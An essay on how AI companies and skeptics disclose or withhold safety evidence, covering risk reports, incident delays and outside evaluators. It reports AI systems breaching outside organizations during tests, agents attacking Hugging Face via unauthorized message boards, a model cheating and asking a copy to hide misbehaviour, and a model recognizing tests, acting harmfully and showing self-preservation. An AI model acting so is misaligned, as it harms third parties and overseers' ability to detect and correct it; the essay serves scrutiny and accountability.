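- In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups to produce novel weapons, and called the risk low but very uncertain.
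- On 26 May it revised its threshold for novel weapons, "to better track the threat model of concern", as Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page. A model now crosses it if it can replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a team would otherwise need.
- On 9 June, in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

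Mowshowitz thought the new definition described a reasonable main scenario but worried that it ignored other routes to a weapon. It is broader in one respect, because the February description concerned weapons far worse than COVID-19 and the new definition also covers weapons about as bad. Outsiders can confirm the dates and compare the wording, but they cannot tell from the card whether Mythos 5 falls short of the new threshold or would have crossed the old one.

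The most serious problem with the February report was one Anthropic did not know about. On 14 August, Anthropic disclosed in its second Risk Report that its biology classifiers had never run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, and covered about 50,000 people and some 133 million exchanges (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the classifiers and the logs that would have revealed the gap. Outside vendors had recruited these people, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker.

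In February Anthropic listed the customers it exempted from the classifiers, including up to 10,000 users at a life sciences company, government users with security clearances, and "a few hundred" others. The list left out 50,000 contractors. The unredacted text contained the same error, so an outsider who read it would also have been misled. A reviewer could have found the omission only by examining the traffic.

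Anthropic then used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to check all the contractors' messages. It flagged 1,197 conversations, of which 757 came from Anthropic's staff and 378 from deliberate safety tests. People read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 others, and found no clearly malicious use, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmful or harmless purposes. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that in a separate incident in April, contractors gained unauthorized access to an unreleased model, and that Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. The company concluded that other problems it did not know about were now more likely, and raised its rating for the risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

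Anthropic gains something from admitting its mistakes, since candour is part of its reputation, but the admission also led to a damaging headline that outsiders didn't have the information to write. Mowshowitz had been skeptical of the Risk Reports and changed his mind. He wrote that he would have expected mistakes about as bad, but not that Anthropic would reveal them all. He added that this holds only if Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst ones.

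Outsiders also depend on Anthropic for evidence of real misuse, because only the company can see what people ask its models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) covers cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, according to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, it blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that might have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Anthropic said the research could also lead to vaccines, but was worried that a military institute would carry it out. It named neither the applicant nor the institute. There are good reasons not to accuse a scientist publicly on such evidence, but readers cannot judge whether this was a weapons project or ordinary virology.

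### Measuring automation from the inside

Anthropic also assesses whether AI could take over AI research, which might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. Some outsiders have checked the evidence for this assessment. The February report rated the risk very low, partly because of a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests.

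In September Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index. The company estimated that Claude "led" under 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising. Anthropic notes that its own models made these ratings.

A model that rates its maker's work might give itself too much credit, but the February figure limits one kind of error. If the rater mistook a tenth of human-led work for work led by Claude, it would have reported at least 10% in February, when Claude led almost nothing. The rise is therefore more credible than the exact level, provided that Anthropic used the same rater and definition for both months. The error could still have grown, because more tasks are hard to classify when people and Claude work together on nearly everything. To check this, someone outside the company would have to classify a sample of the tasks by hand, but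 the tasks are confidential.

Anthropic now uses its own models in several of its safety judgments. Claude Sonnet 5 searched for misuse by contractors, and a copy of Claude Mythos 5 reviewed a section of the August report before publication. Clubic reports that the copy could read internal messages and code, took 24 minutes, and called the section honest and broadly accurate, but found one passage too reassuring. Under Anthropic's policy, once AI can automate research, analysts should consider that AI systems may have manipulated the evidence about their own safety.

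The 26% figure also doesn't show whether Anthropic has passed its own danger point. One test for the company's main threshold is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the pace had doubled. METR studied the same question with confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader of Anthropic's public documents could not have reached the second conclusion with any confidence.

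It is hard to tell whether a commercial motive would push the index up or down, because a high figure may alarm legislators but impress investors. Anthropic had to consider both. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company's share sale that November valued it at $1.5 trillion.

### How long incidents stayed private

The companies have reported some bad news quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Incidents in which AI systems had broken into something took much longer to become public.

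| Incident | When it happened | Disclosure | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent gains access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | To the Australian government, 10 September | 84 days |
| Claude models breach outside organizations during tests | From April 2026 | To the public, 30 July | 3 to 4 months after the first |
| Google's case | May 2026 | Confirmed in September | 3 to 5 months |
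| Anthropic's missing biology classifiers | May 2025 to April 2026 | To the public, 14 August 2026 | 3½ to 4½ months after the gap closed |

Each interval combines the time a company took to notice with the time it took to tell anyone. Anthropic's delay was mostly in noticing its breaches. It found them in a review of past tests that it began after learning that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI traced that attack to its own agents on 20 July, so Anthropic probably published within about ten days of starting the review. Mowshowitz counts 141,006 occasions when Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during testing, and asks how confident the company can be in monitoring that missed them all.

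The usual defence of delay, that the affected organization needs time to close the hole before others hear of it, is a sound reason not to tell the public immediately. It does not justify the 84 days OpenAI took to tell the government whose portal its agent had entered, because earlier notice would have helped the government protect the portal. Even if OpenAI noticed the entry only on 20 July, when it was already investigating its agents, it took another 52 days to report it.

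Anthropic's policy allows a delay in reporting safety failures such as the classifier gap. The company generally reports departures from its stated safeguards in its next Risk Report, which appears every three to six months. This is convenient and gives the company time to investigate before it publishes. But between May 2025 and August 2026, nobody outside the company could take into account a gap that involved 50,000 people.

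A company is also the first to interpret its own incidents. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its breaches were best understood as the result of a badly configured test, not as evidence that Claude had misaligned goals. It later walked that letter back, according to a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Both explanations may be partly true, since a badly configured test gives a model an opportunity, and how the model uses it is evidence about the model.

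OpenAI's defence is that it acts on what it finds. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it explained that the Hugging Face incident and the evidence on Astra had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring and containment during training. It paused some training to do so. These steps took time and money, and they are better evidence of concern than a statement would be, but they don't explain why the Australian government had to wait another three weeks after that post.

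### Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

The clearest reports of secrecy at Google DeepMind concern its commercial interests. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Staff described stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some said managers had blocked research that might help competitors or reflect badly on Google's Gemini models.

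Google replied that it was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish and contribute to research. A six-month delay protects a product's lead, but a result that is dangerous in itself would be almost as dangerous six months later. If the report is accurate, safety was at most a minor reason for the embargo. A rule against unflattering comparisons would harm outside scrutiny more than the embargo, because it removes exactly the results a company has reason to hide.

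DeepMind still publishes some of its safety reasoning. Its argument that its models were not yet able to scheme was detailed enough for outside reviewers to assess it and publish their advice in 2026. But outsiders can't tell how many unfavourable papers were never published, and the laboratory has given no count.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. publishes almost nothing. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. Its stated plan was to release no product before a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure would not distract it from safety. Investors valued it at about $32 billion in April 2025. It has not explained its technical approach and has published nothing comparable to Anthropic's Risk Reports or OpenAI's framework.

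Safe Superintelligence has no product that could harm customers, so in one sense it has less to hide. Its silence also spares it the headlines Anthropic got for disclosing unfavorable findings. The company may be silent partly because publishing its research could be dangerous, but Ilya Sutskever's public remarks don't settle this. In a November 2025 interview, he declined to discuss one of his research ideas, saying that not all machine-learning ideas were discussed freely any more. He may have withheld it because it is dangerous, or only because it is valuable.

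In the same interview, Sutskever said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine powerful systems they have not seen. The same reasoning supports showing outsiders a company's safety plan for such a system well before the system exists, while they still have time to find mistakes in the plan.

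## What AI risk skeptics and their companies keep closed

The founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence have warned that advanced AI could be catastrophically dangerous. Other prominent people in the field think this danger is small, remote or overstated, and some of them run or fund companies that also keep secrets. These AI risk skeptics can withhold results, reasons, evidence and failures, just as those who warn of the danger can.

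| Skeptic | Position | Financial interest in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Professor at New York University; executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs; at Meta until the end of 2025 | Founder's stake in AMI Labs |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Meta | Controls Meta through his shares |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI | Large shareholding in Nvidia |
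| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; director of Meta | Investments in many AI companies |
| Andrew Ng | Founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI; head of the investment firm AI Fund; director of Amazon | Stakes in these companies |
| Melanie Mitchell | Professor at the Santa Fe Institute | A book on AI |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Computer scientists at Princeton University | A book and a newsletter |
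| Gary Marcus | Professor emeritus at New York University | Books, talks and a newsletter; sold an AI start-up to Uber in 2016 |

The label "skeptic" fits some of these people only loosely. Zuckerberg's company, Meta, tests its models for loss of control, which it counts among the catastrophic risks. Marcus mainly doubts that today's methods will produce human-level AI, but he wants regulation and signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

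### Arguments anyone can read

LeCun thinks language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, cannot reach human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text and have a poor grasp of the physical world. He also thinks engineers can gradually make better systems safe, as they did with jet engines, and that an intelligent machine would not want to dominate anyone unless someone designed it to.

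LeCun described the kind of system he would build in a 2022 paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", which he posted on a public review site for comment. The system would use a "world model" to predict the outcome of each possible action, and choose the action with the lowest "cost", a number that measures how undesirable an outcome is. Designers would set part of the cost calculation, and learning could not change that part. LeCun's hopes for safety rest largely on it.

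His laboratory at Meta then published a series of models based on the idea. One of them, V-JEPA 2, came out in 2025 with its code and weights. It learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting an abstract description of the missing parts. After training on another 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up unfamiliar objects.

Because LeCun published his design, critics could examine the part that was supposed to make it safe. In 2023 the researcher Steven Byrnes argued that nobody knows how to write a fixed cost function that would make a machine care about people, and that without one the design would produce a capable agent that doesn't care about them. Byrnes may be wrong, but he could quote the passages he objected to, whereas Charlie Steiner, who doubted MIRI's new programme in 2018, had only a few general sentences to go on.

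LeCun has also made predictions that others could test. In a January 2022 interview he said that a language model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were getting this right. The prediction failed publicly, though his wider view could still hold, since a model may answer correctly about tables without understanding much physics.

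LeCun's financial position has changed since then. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in December 2013 as founding director of its Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) (Fortune, 2025). In November 2025 he told colleagues that he would leave to start a company that Meta planned to partner with (Bloomberg, *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup*, 2025). The company, AMI Labs, announced about $1 billion in funding in March 2026 and said that it would publish papers and release much of its code. LeCun now stands to gain if investors lose faith in language models. He held his opinion of them for years before he had a financial stake in it, but the stake gives him a reason not to change his mind.

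Ng and Andreessen have argued in public too. Ng wrote in his newsletter in 2023 that he had tried to get GPT-4 to destroy humanity. He gave it a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, told it to cut carbon emissions, and pointed out that people cause them. GPT-4 did not use the command, even when he varied the request. Anyone with access to GPT-4 could repeat the test, but it is weak evidence about later systems, which work through long tasks with much less supervision.

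In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen argued that AI is code that people own and control and has no goals of its own. He does not appeal to private evidence, but his firm has some, because it has invested in both OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, and investors often learn about unreleased products and internal plans. If anything he has seen at these companies counts against his argument, his readers will not learn about it.

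Among the skeptics, the academics have the least to keep secret. Mitchell argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that machines will accumulate until they overtake us, because human intelligence depends on common sense, a body and a social life. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", expect AI to change the world over decades, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. They think familiar measures such as audits, monitoring and limited access rights can keep AI under control. These arguments are public and rest mostly on published research and history.

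AI risk skeptics rely on the public record, and companies decide much of what enters it. In June 2026, a skeptic could have written that no AI model had ever broken into an outside organization during a test. The public record would have supported this, but Claude models had begun doing so in April, and even Anthropic had not noticed. The skeptic would have misled people without hiding anything, because the argument that ordinary controls work depends on how often they fail, and mostly only the companies can count the failures.

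### What Meta publishes and withholds

FAIR had a reputation for publishing freely, but in 2025 The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* reported that Meta had added another review before the laboratory could publish. Six people familiar with the matter said some members saw it as a new restriction on their freedom. Meta had also been pushing FAIR to contribute more to its products and spend less time sharing research, which can help competitors. Two of the sources said the publishing change bothered Yann LeCun so much that in September he mused about resigning. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* adds that he was reacting to Meta's choice of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of its superintelligence group as well.

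heise's *FAIR* reports that a Meta spokesperson replied that the company had not prevented researchers from publishing. The reply and the complaint can both be true, because an extra review can delay or discourage a paper without blocking it. The reported motive was commercial, as with Google DeepMind's embargo, and nobody seems to have claimed that FAIR's papers were dangerous.

Meta has also closed its main models. It used to release the weights of its Llama models, so anyone with the hardware could test them, but it released Muse Spark in April 2026 without the weights. *Life After Llama*, an article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as a turn away from Meta's earlier strategy. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its rules for dangerous capabilities, still lists independent inspection among the benefits of open models. Without the weights, outsiders depend more on Meta's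 own reports.

Under the framework, Meta publishes a "preparedness report" with each major release. Meta may redact trade secrets, but promises to explain its redactions as far as it can without creating undue risk. It also assesses the danger from models it uses internally, but promises only a summary of those assessments, and only to "relevant authorities". Anthropic, by contrast, covers such models in its public Risk Reports.

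Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* includes much that a company worried only about its image would have left out. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would materially help people make biological or chemical weapons. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, found that the model recognized tests as tests more often than any other it had examined. In follow-up work, Meta found signs that this had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Muse Spark took harmful actions in pursuit of its goals 47.7% of the time in one test, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta also writes that the model showed some tendency towards self-preservation in controlled settings.

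That finding bears on LeCun's claim that machines won't have such drives unless someone builds them in, since Meta presumably did not mean to build this one. LeCun could answer that language models imitate the people whose text they learned from, which is one of his reasons for wanting a different design. The evidence is public because Meta released the number even though it was embarrassing.

Like Anthropic, Meta keeps some of its safeguards against weapons secret because a full description would weaken them. But it also gives no figures for how well its assistant follows its rules on ordinary harmful content. Meta says the assistant met internal thresholds, which it set partly by looking at competitors' systems. The percentage of rule violations would help an attacker very little, so danger is a poor explanation for leaving it out.

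### The break-in during testing

On 5 August 2026 The Information reported that a Meta model had breached an unnamed company's systems and altered them. Meta confirmed the breach the same day. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports Meta's explanation that Irregular, an independent company that runs security tests for Meta, had set up a test wrongly and left the model connected to the internet. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, a Reuters report, names the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Irregular said this was the same fault that had affected Anthropic, and that the model had not escaped from a closed environment.

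Meta said that Irregular, the third-party evaluator that made the mistake, had told it about the breach, so Meta's own monitoring may have missed it. Anthropic had announced its breaches after reviewing its own records, but Meta spoke on the day the story was already in the press, so it is unclear whether or when it would have done so unprompted. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

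Two days later US Senator Blunt Rochester wrote to Zuckerberg to ask for a timeline, the model's instructions, full transcripts of the test and a list of any earlier incidents (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She also asked when Meta had told the affected company and whether it had told any federal agency. Meta had until 7 September to reply.

The date of the breach matters because Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is dated 9 July. In it, Meta wrote that it could not rule out "high risk" hacking ability in the model before safeguards, but that the remaining risk after them was "moderate or lower". It gave the model the same rating for loss of control. If the breach happened before 9 July, the report left out the most relevant event in the model's history, perhaps because Meta did not yet know of it. If it happened later, Meta's framework calls for a timely update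 when a major incident materially changes its risk assessment, but Meta decides whether this one did.

A critic told The Record that Irregular's own account lacked dates, the names of the people responsible for the corrections, and criteria for verifying the improvements. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. Publishing the missing facts would not help anyone break into a computer.

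### The delayed agent

In September 2026, after several AI leaders had called for slower development, Zuckerberg replied that Meta had already held back Muse, its personal AI agent, for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to go first. According to Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar* (2026), he said this was part of the job.

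Zuckerberg used the delay of Meta's Muse AI launch to argue that every laboratory has an incentive to be careful. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he argued that people will not use agents that act against their wishes, and that companies whose AI causes harm will face serious legal and financial consequences. Huang made a similar case that week. He called safety an engineering problem, said that people can control what they have built, and expected the market to hold companies to account.

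The argument is public and worth taking seriously, but it depends on disclosure more than its proponents admit. Customers can punish a careless company only if they find out what it did. Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks. On 25 September, The Information reported that an outside researcher had found a flaw that could have given an attacker access to users' emails and files. Meta had initially rated the flaw at the third-highest of its five severity levels. Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* notes that Meta had not previously disclosed it. People who downloaded Muse in those two weeks therefore did so without knowing about the flaw.

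Reports about the delay are mixed. Koebler's *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (2026) revealed another flaw, which could have let a user reach sensitive internal databases at Meta. UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta's Muse AI agent before launch* summarizes the story, which drew on internal messages and a source at the company. Engineers found several flaws in the weeks before the launch and worked nights and weekends to fix them. The source said they had to finish without delaying the launch, and called the result hasty and poorly thought out.

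This doesn't disprove what Zuckerberg said. Meta may well have spent months on safety and then found new flaws near the end, at least one of which involved a weakness in widely used software that came to light only in July. It also had good reason to fix the flaws before talking about them. But Zuckerberg didn't say what Meta had tested or changed during those months, or what would have made it delay the launch again. Outsiders have to rely on his statement about the delay and an anonymous employee's account of the rush.

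### Whether profit makes secrecy worse

Some people think, with some reason, that a company's secrets deserve more suspicion than a nonprofit's because companies seek profit. Meta loses customers if it publicizes the flaws in its agent, while MIRI had no product that a bad result could hurt. The reported review at FAIR also protected Meta's position in the market, which does nothing for anyone else's safety.

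The best reply is that secrecy deprives outsiders of the same check whatever its motive. Nonprofits have interests too, including donations, status, and the beliefs that brought their staff together. Commercial secrets may even be easier to uncover. Meta offers up to $300,000 to anyone who finds a way out of Muse's virtual machine, the isolated environment where each copy of the agent runs, and journalists and senators have reasons to look for trouble at Meta. By 5 October, about a month after the launch, the public knew about both security problems. If MIRI had not announced that its research programme had failed, hardly anyone outside MIRI could have found out.

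An organization's motives help outsiders guess what it leaves out. A company is most likely to omit security failures, unflattering comparisons with rivals, and research that would help competitors. An organization that warns of catastrophe is most likely to omit failed projects and evidence that the danger is further off. Jessica Taylor, for example, says people around MIRI discouraged her from publishing an estimate of that kind. A profit motive is a good reason to ask Meta for its incident records first, but it doesn't show that Meta's reports are less accurate than a charity's.

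### Who has to prove what

Skeptics sometimes claim that they need to disclose less because the burden of proof lies with those who predict catastrophe. Ng has said that he can't prove AI won't wipe out humanity, any more than he can prove that our radio signals won't attract hostile aliens. Andreessen complains in his essay that predictions of doom offer no testable hypothesis. In the most careful version of the argument, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, since there are no comparable past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. They wrote that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on contested beliefs that it cannot justify to them.

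This is a strong argument against demanding laws on the basis of secret research, and it applies fully to a group that asks for a halt to AI development but won't show why. It also explains why Mitchell, who assesses other people's claims using public evidence, has little more to disclose.

Whoever makes a claim bears the burden of supporting it, and some skeptics make claims of their own. When Meta rates the remaining risk from its model as "moderate or lower", it makes a claim about a product that only it can fully inspect. People would not let a drug company dismiss questions about side effects by saying that its critics had not proved any. The comparison is imperfect because a catastrophe, unlike a drug, can't be tested in a trial. Meta therefore can't reasonably be expected to prove that disaster will never happen, but it can publish its test results and disclose when things went wrong.

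The evidence needed to justify a precaution also depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a precaution would halve its probability. If the precaution costs 1 unit, it is worth taking if the probability is above 0.2%, since 0.002 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 1. If it costs 100 units, the probability has to be above 20%. A skeptic can reject the expensive precaution just by showing that the evidence for a high probability is poor. Rejecting the cheap one takes positive grounds for believing that the probability is below 0.2%, so it isn't enough to point out that nobody has proved a 5% risk.

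Publishing the date of a break-in is a far less burdensome precaution than halting AI development, so Meta would need a much better reason to refuse it than the weakness of other people's forecasts.

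## Ways to check secret work without publishing it

Some safety evidence is too dangerous to publish, such as a full description of the filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a weapon. A company can still show it to an outside reviewer who reports on it. Readers then have to trust the reviewer instead of the company, so it matters what the reviewer saw, who picked them, and whether they could publish a conclusion the company disliked.

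### Review by a few experts

The simplest method is to show the work to a few experts who promise to keep the details to themselves, as MIRI did with its unpublished result in 2016. Anthropic has done this on a larger scale with its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage by covertly working against the people using it. Anthropic picked METR as the reviewer and gave it the unredacted report. METR (2026) published its review in March, with an appendix on how it conducted the review.

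METR's review assessed Anthropic's five redactions, four labelled as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found the first four fairly labelled, though one was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. It thought the public safety label should also have mentioned the company's operational security. It also thought that disclosing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about one of them. Readers of the public version could not have worked this out themselves, and Anthropic's own assurance would have been weaker evidence.

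Reviewers can find a bad argument in a document more easily than a false statement. In a pilot review of an earlier report, METR (2025) read an unredacted draft of a critique by one of Anthropic's internal teams. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on, but it could not publish the answers. Such a reviewer has to assume that the company answers honestly and knows the facts, and Anthropic did not know about the gap in its biology classifiers.

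Biologists tried expert review on a more dangerous subject in 2011. Two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts that advises the US government, read both manuscripts and in December recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work.

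The plan depended on sending the missing details privately to scientists and health officials who needed them, but the government found no workable way to do that. In March 2012 the board considered revised manuscripts and new information and reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had designed the meeting to produce that result.

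The board had advantages over most reviewers of AI research. The scientists had not chosen its members, and the public knew the papers existed and what the argument was about. But it saw the work late, after Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. An AI group that wants to publish a redacted paper would likewise have to decide in advance who may read the rest, and how.

### Testing under a nondisclosure agreement

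An evaluator who can run the model depends less on the developer's account of it. METR tested GPT-5 under a nondisclosure agreement before the model's release in August 2025. It noted in its report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication. METR included the same note in its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

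Lucas Sato of METR later listed what the GPT-5 report left out: details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR sent OpenAI. He said the omissions did not affect the report's conclusions or tone. According to METR, both sides informally understood that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, not approving conclusions about safety. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

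OpenAI does not seem to have used its approval power to hide bad news about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wrote that it had caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. It also wrote that, in incidents at OpenAI, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This is some evidence of good faith, although readers see only reports that OpenAI approved.

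Suppose an evaluator writes ten reports, three of them unfavourable, and the company blocks two of those three. Readers see one unfavourable report in eight instead of three in ten. If the evaluator is allowed to announce each blocked report, readers know that two are missing and can draw their own conclusions. Evaluators who cannot publish every detail should at least be free to make that announcement.

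METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several companies at once. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company is releasing a model, so a company cannot avoid scrutiny by keeping a model in-house, though it can still decline to take part.

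METR doesn't call any of this auditing, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that it never meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Companies also take a risk when they share secrets with a small nonprofit. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In one, attackers stole a key to public models. Stealing an unreleased model's records would do far more damage.

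### Investigation after an incident

OpenAI brought in outsiders after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits.

OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises. They asked how it had compiled the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. They then pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set during a third visit. In total, they received about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was far too much to read in six days, so they had AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable",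 do much of the analysis.

OpenAI also set the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July and so left out the unauthorized message boards that agents had been using in training since May. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary that the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The public therefore got an independent account of what the agents did, but no independent judgment of whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

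OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. The investigators opened the report by stating that they had marked every place where OpenAI removed something important to their conclusions. Their private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others, and readers cannot check whether those paraphrases are fair.

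The investigators took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. They also disclosed that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their substantive claims. The disclosure makes the report more credible, but investigators will face the same pressure as long as companies can choose whether to be investigated.

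### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on how a company monitors its models, which outsiders cannot see by testing the models. Evaluators who work inside the company for months might notice both kinds of problem.

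In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such "embedded" evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

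Anthropic soon softened its position, at least towards METR. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms and describes a three-tier system in which newer evaluators get less access and need approval to publish. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its contract in detail.

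| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator can see | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Approval before publication |
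| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training records and approved staff, for four months | Redaction of confidential information, but not of a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | Redactions, and a ban on publishing results about internal-only models |

The ban in the last row is the most serious restriction. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public won't see those results, and the complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to Greenblatt, an internal model did most of the work in the Hugging Face attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. A ban like this one would have kept most of that information from the public.

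Staff can tell evaluators about things the evaluators would not think to ask about, but OpenAI limits these conversations. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo Research, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the four evaluators could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

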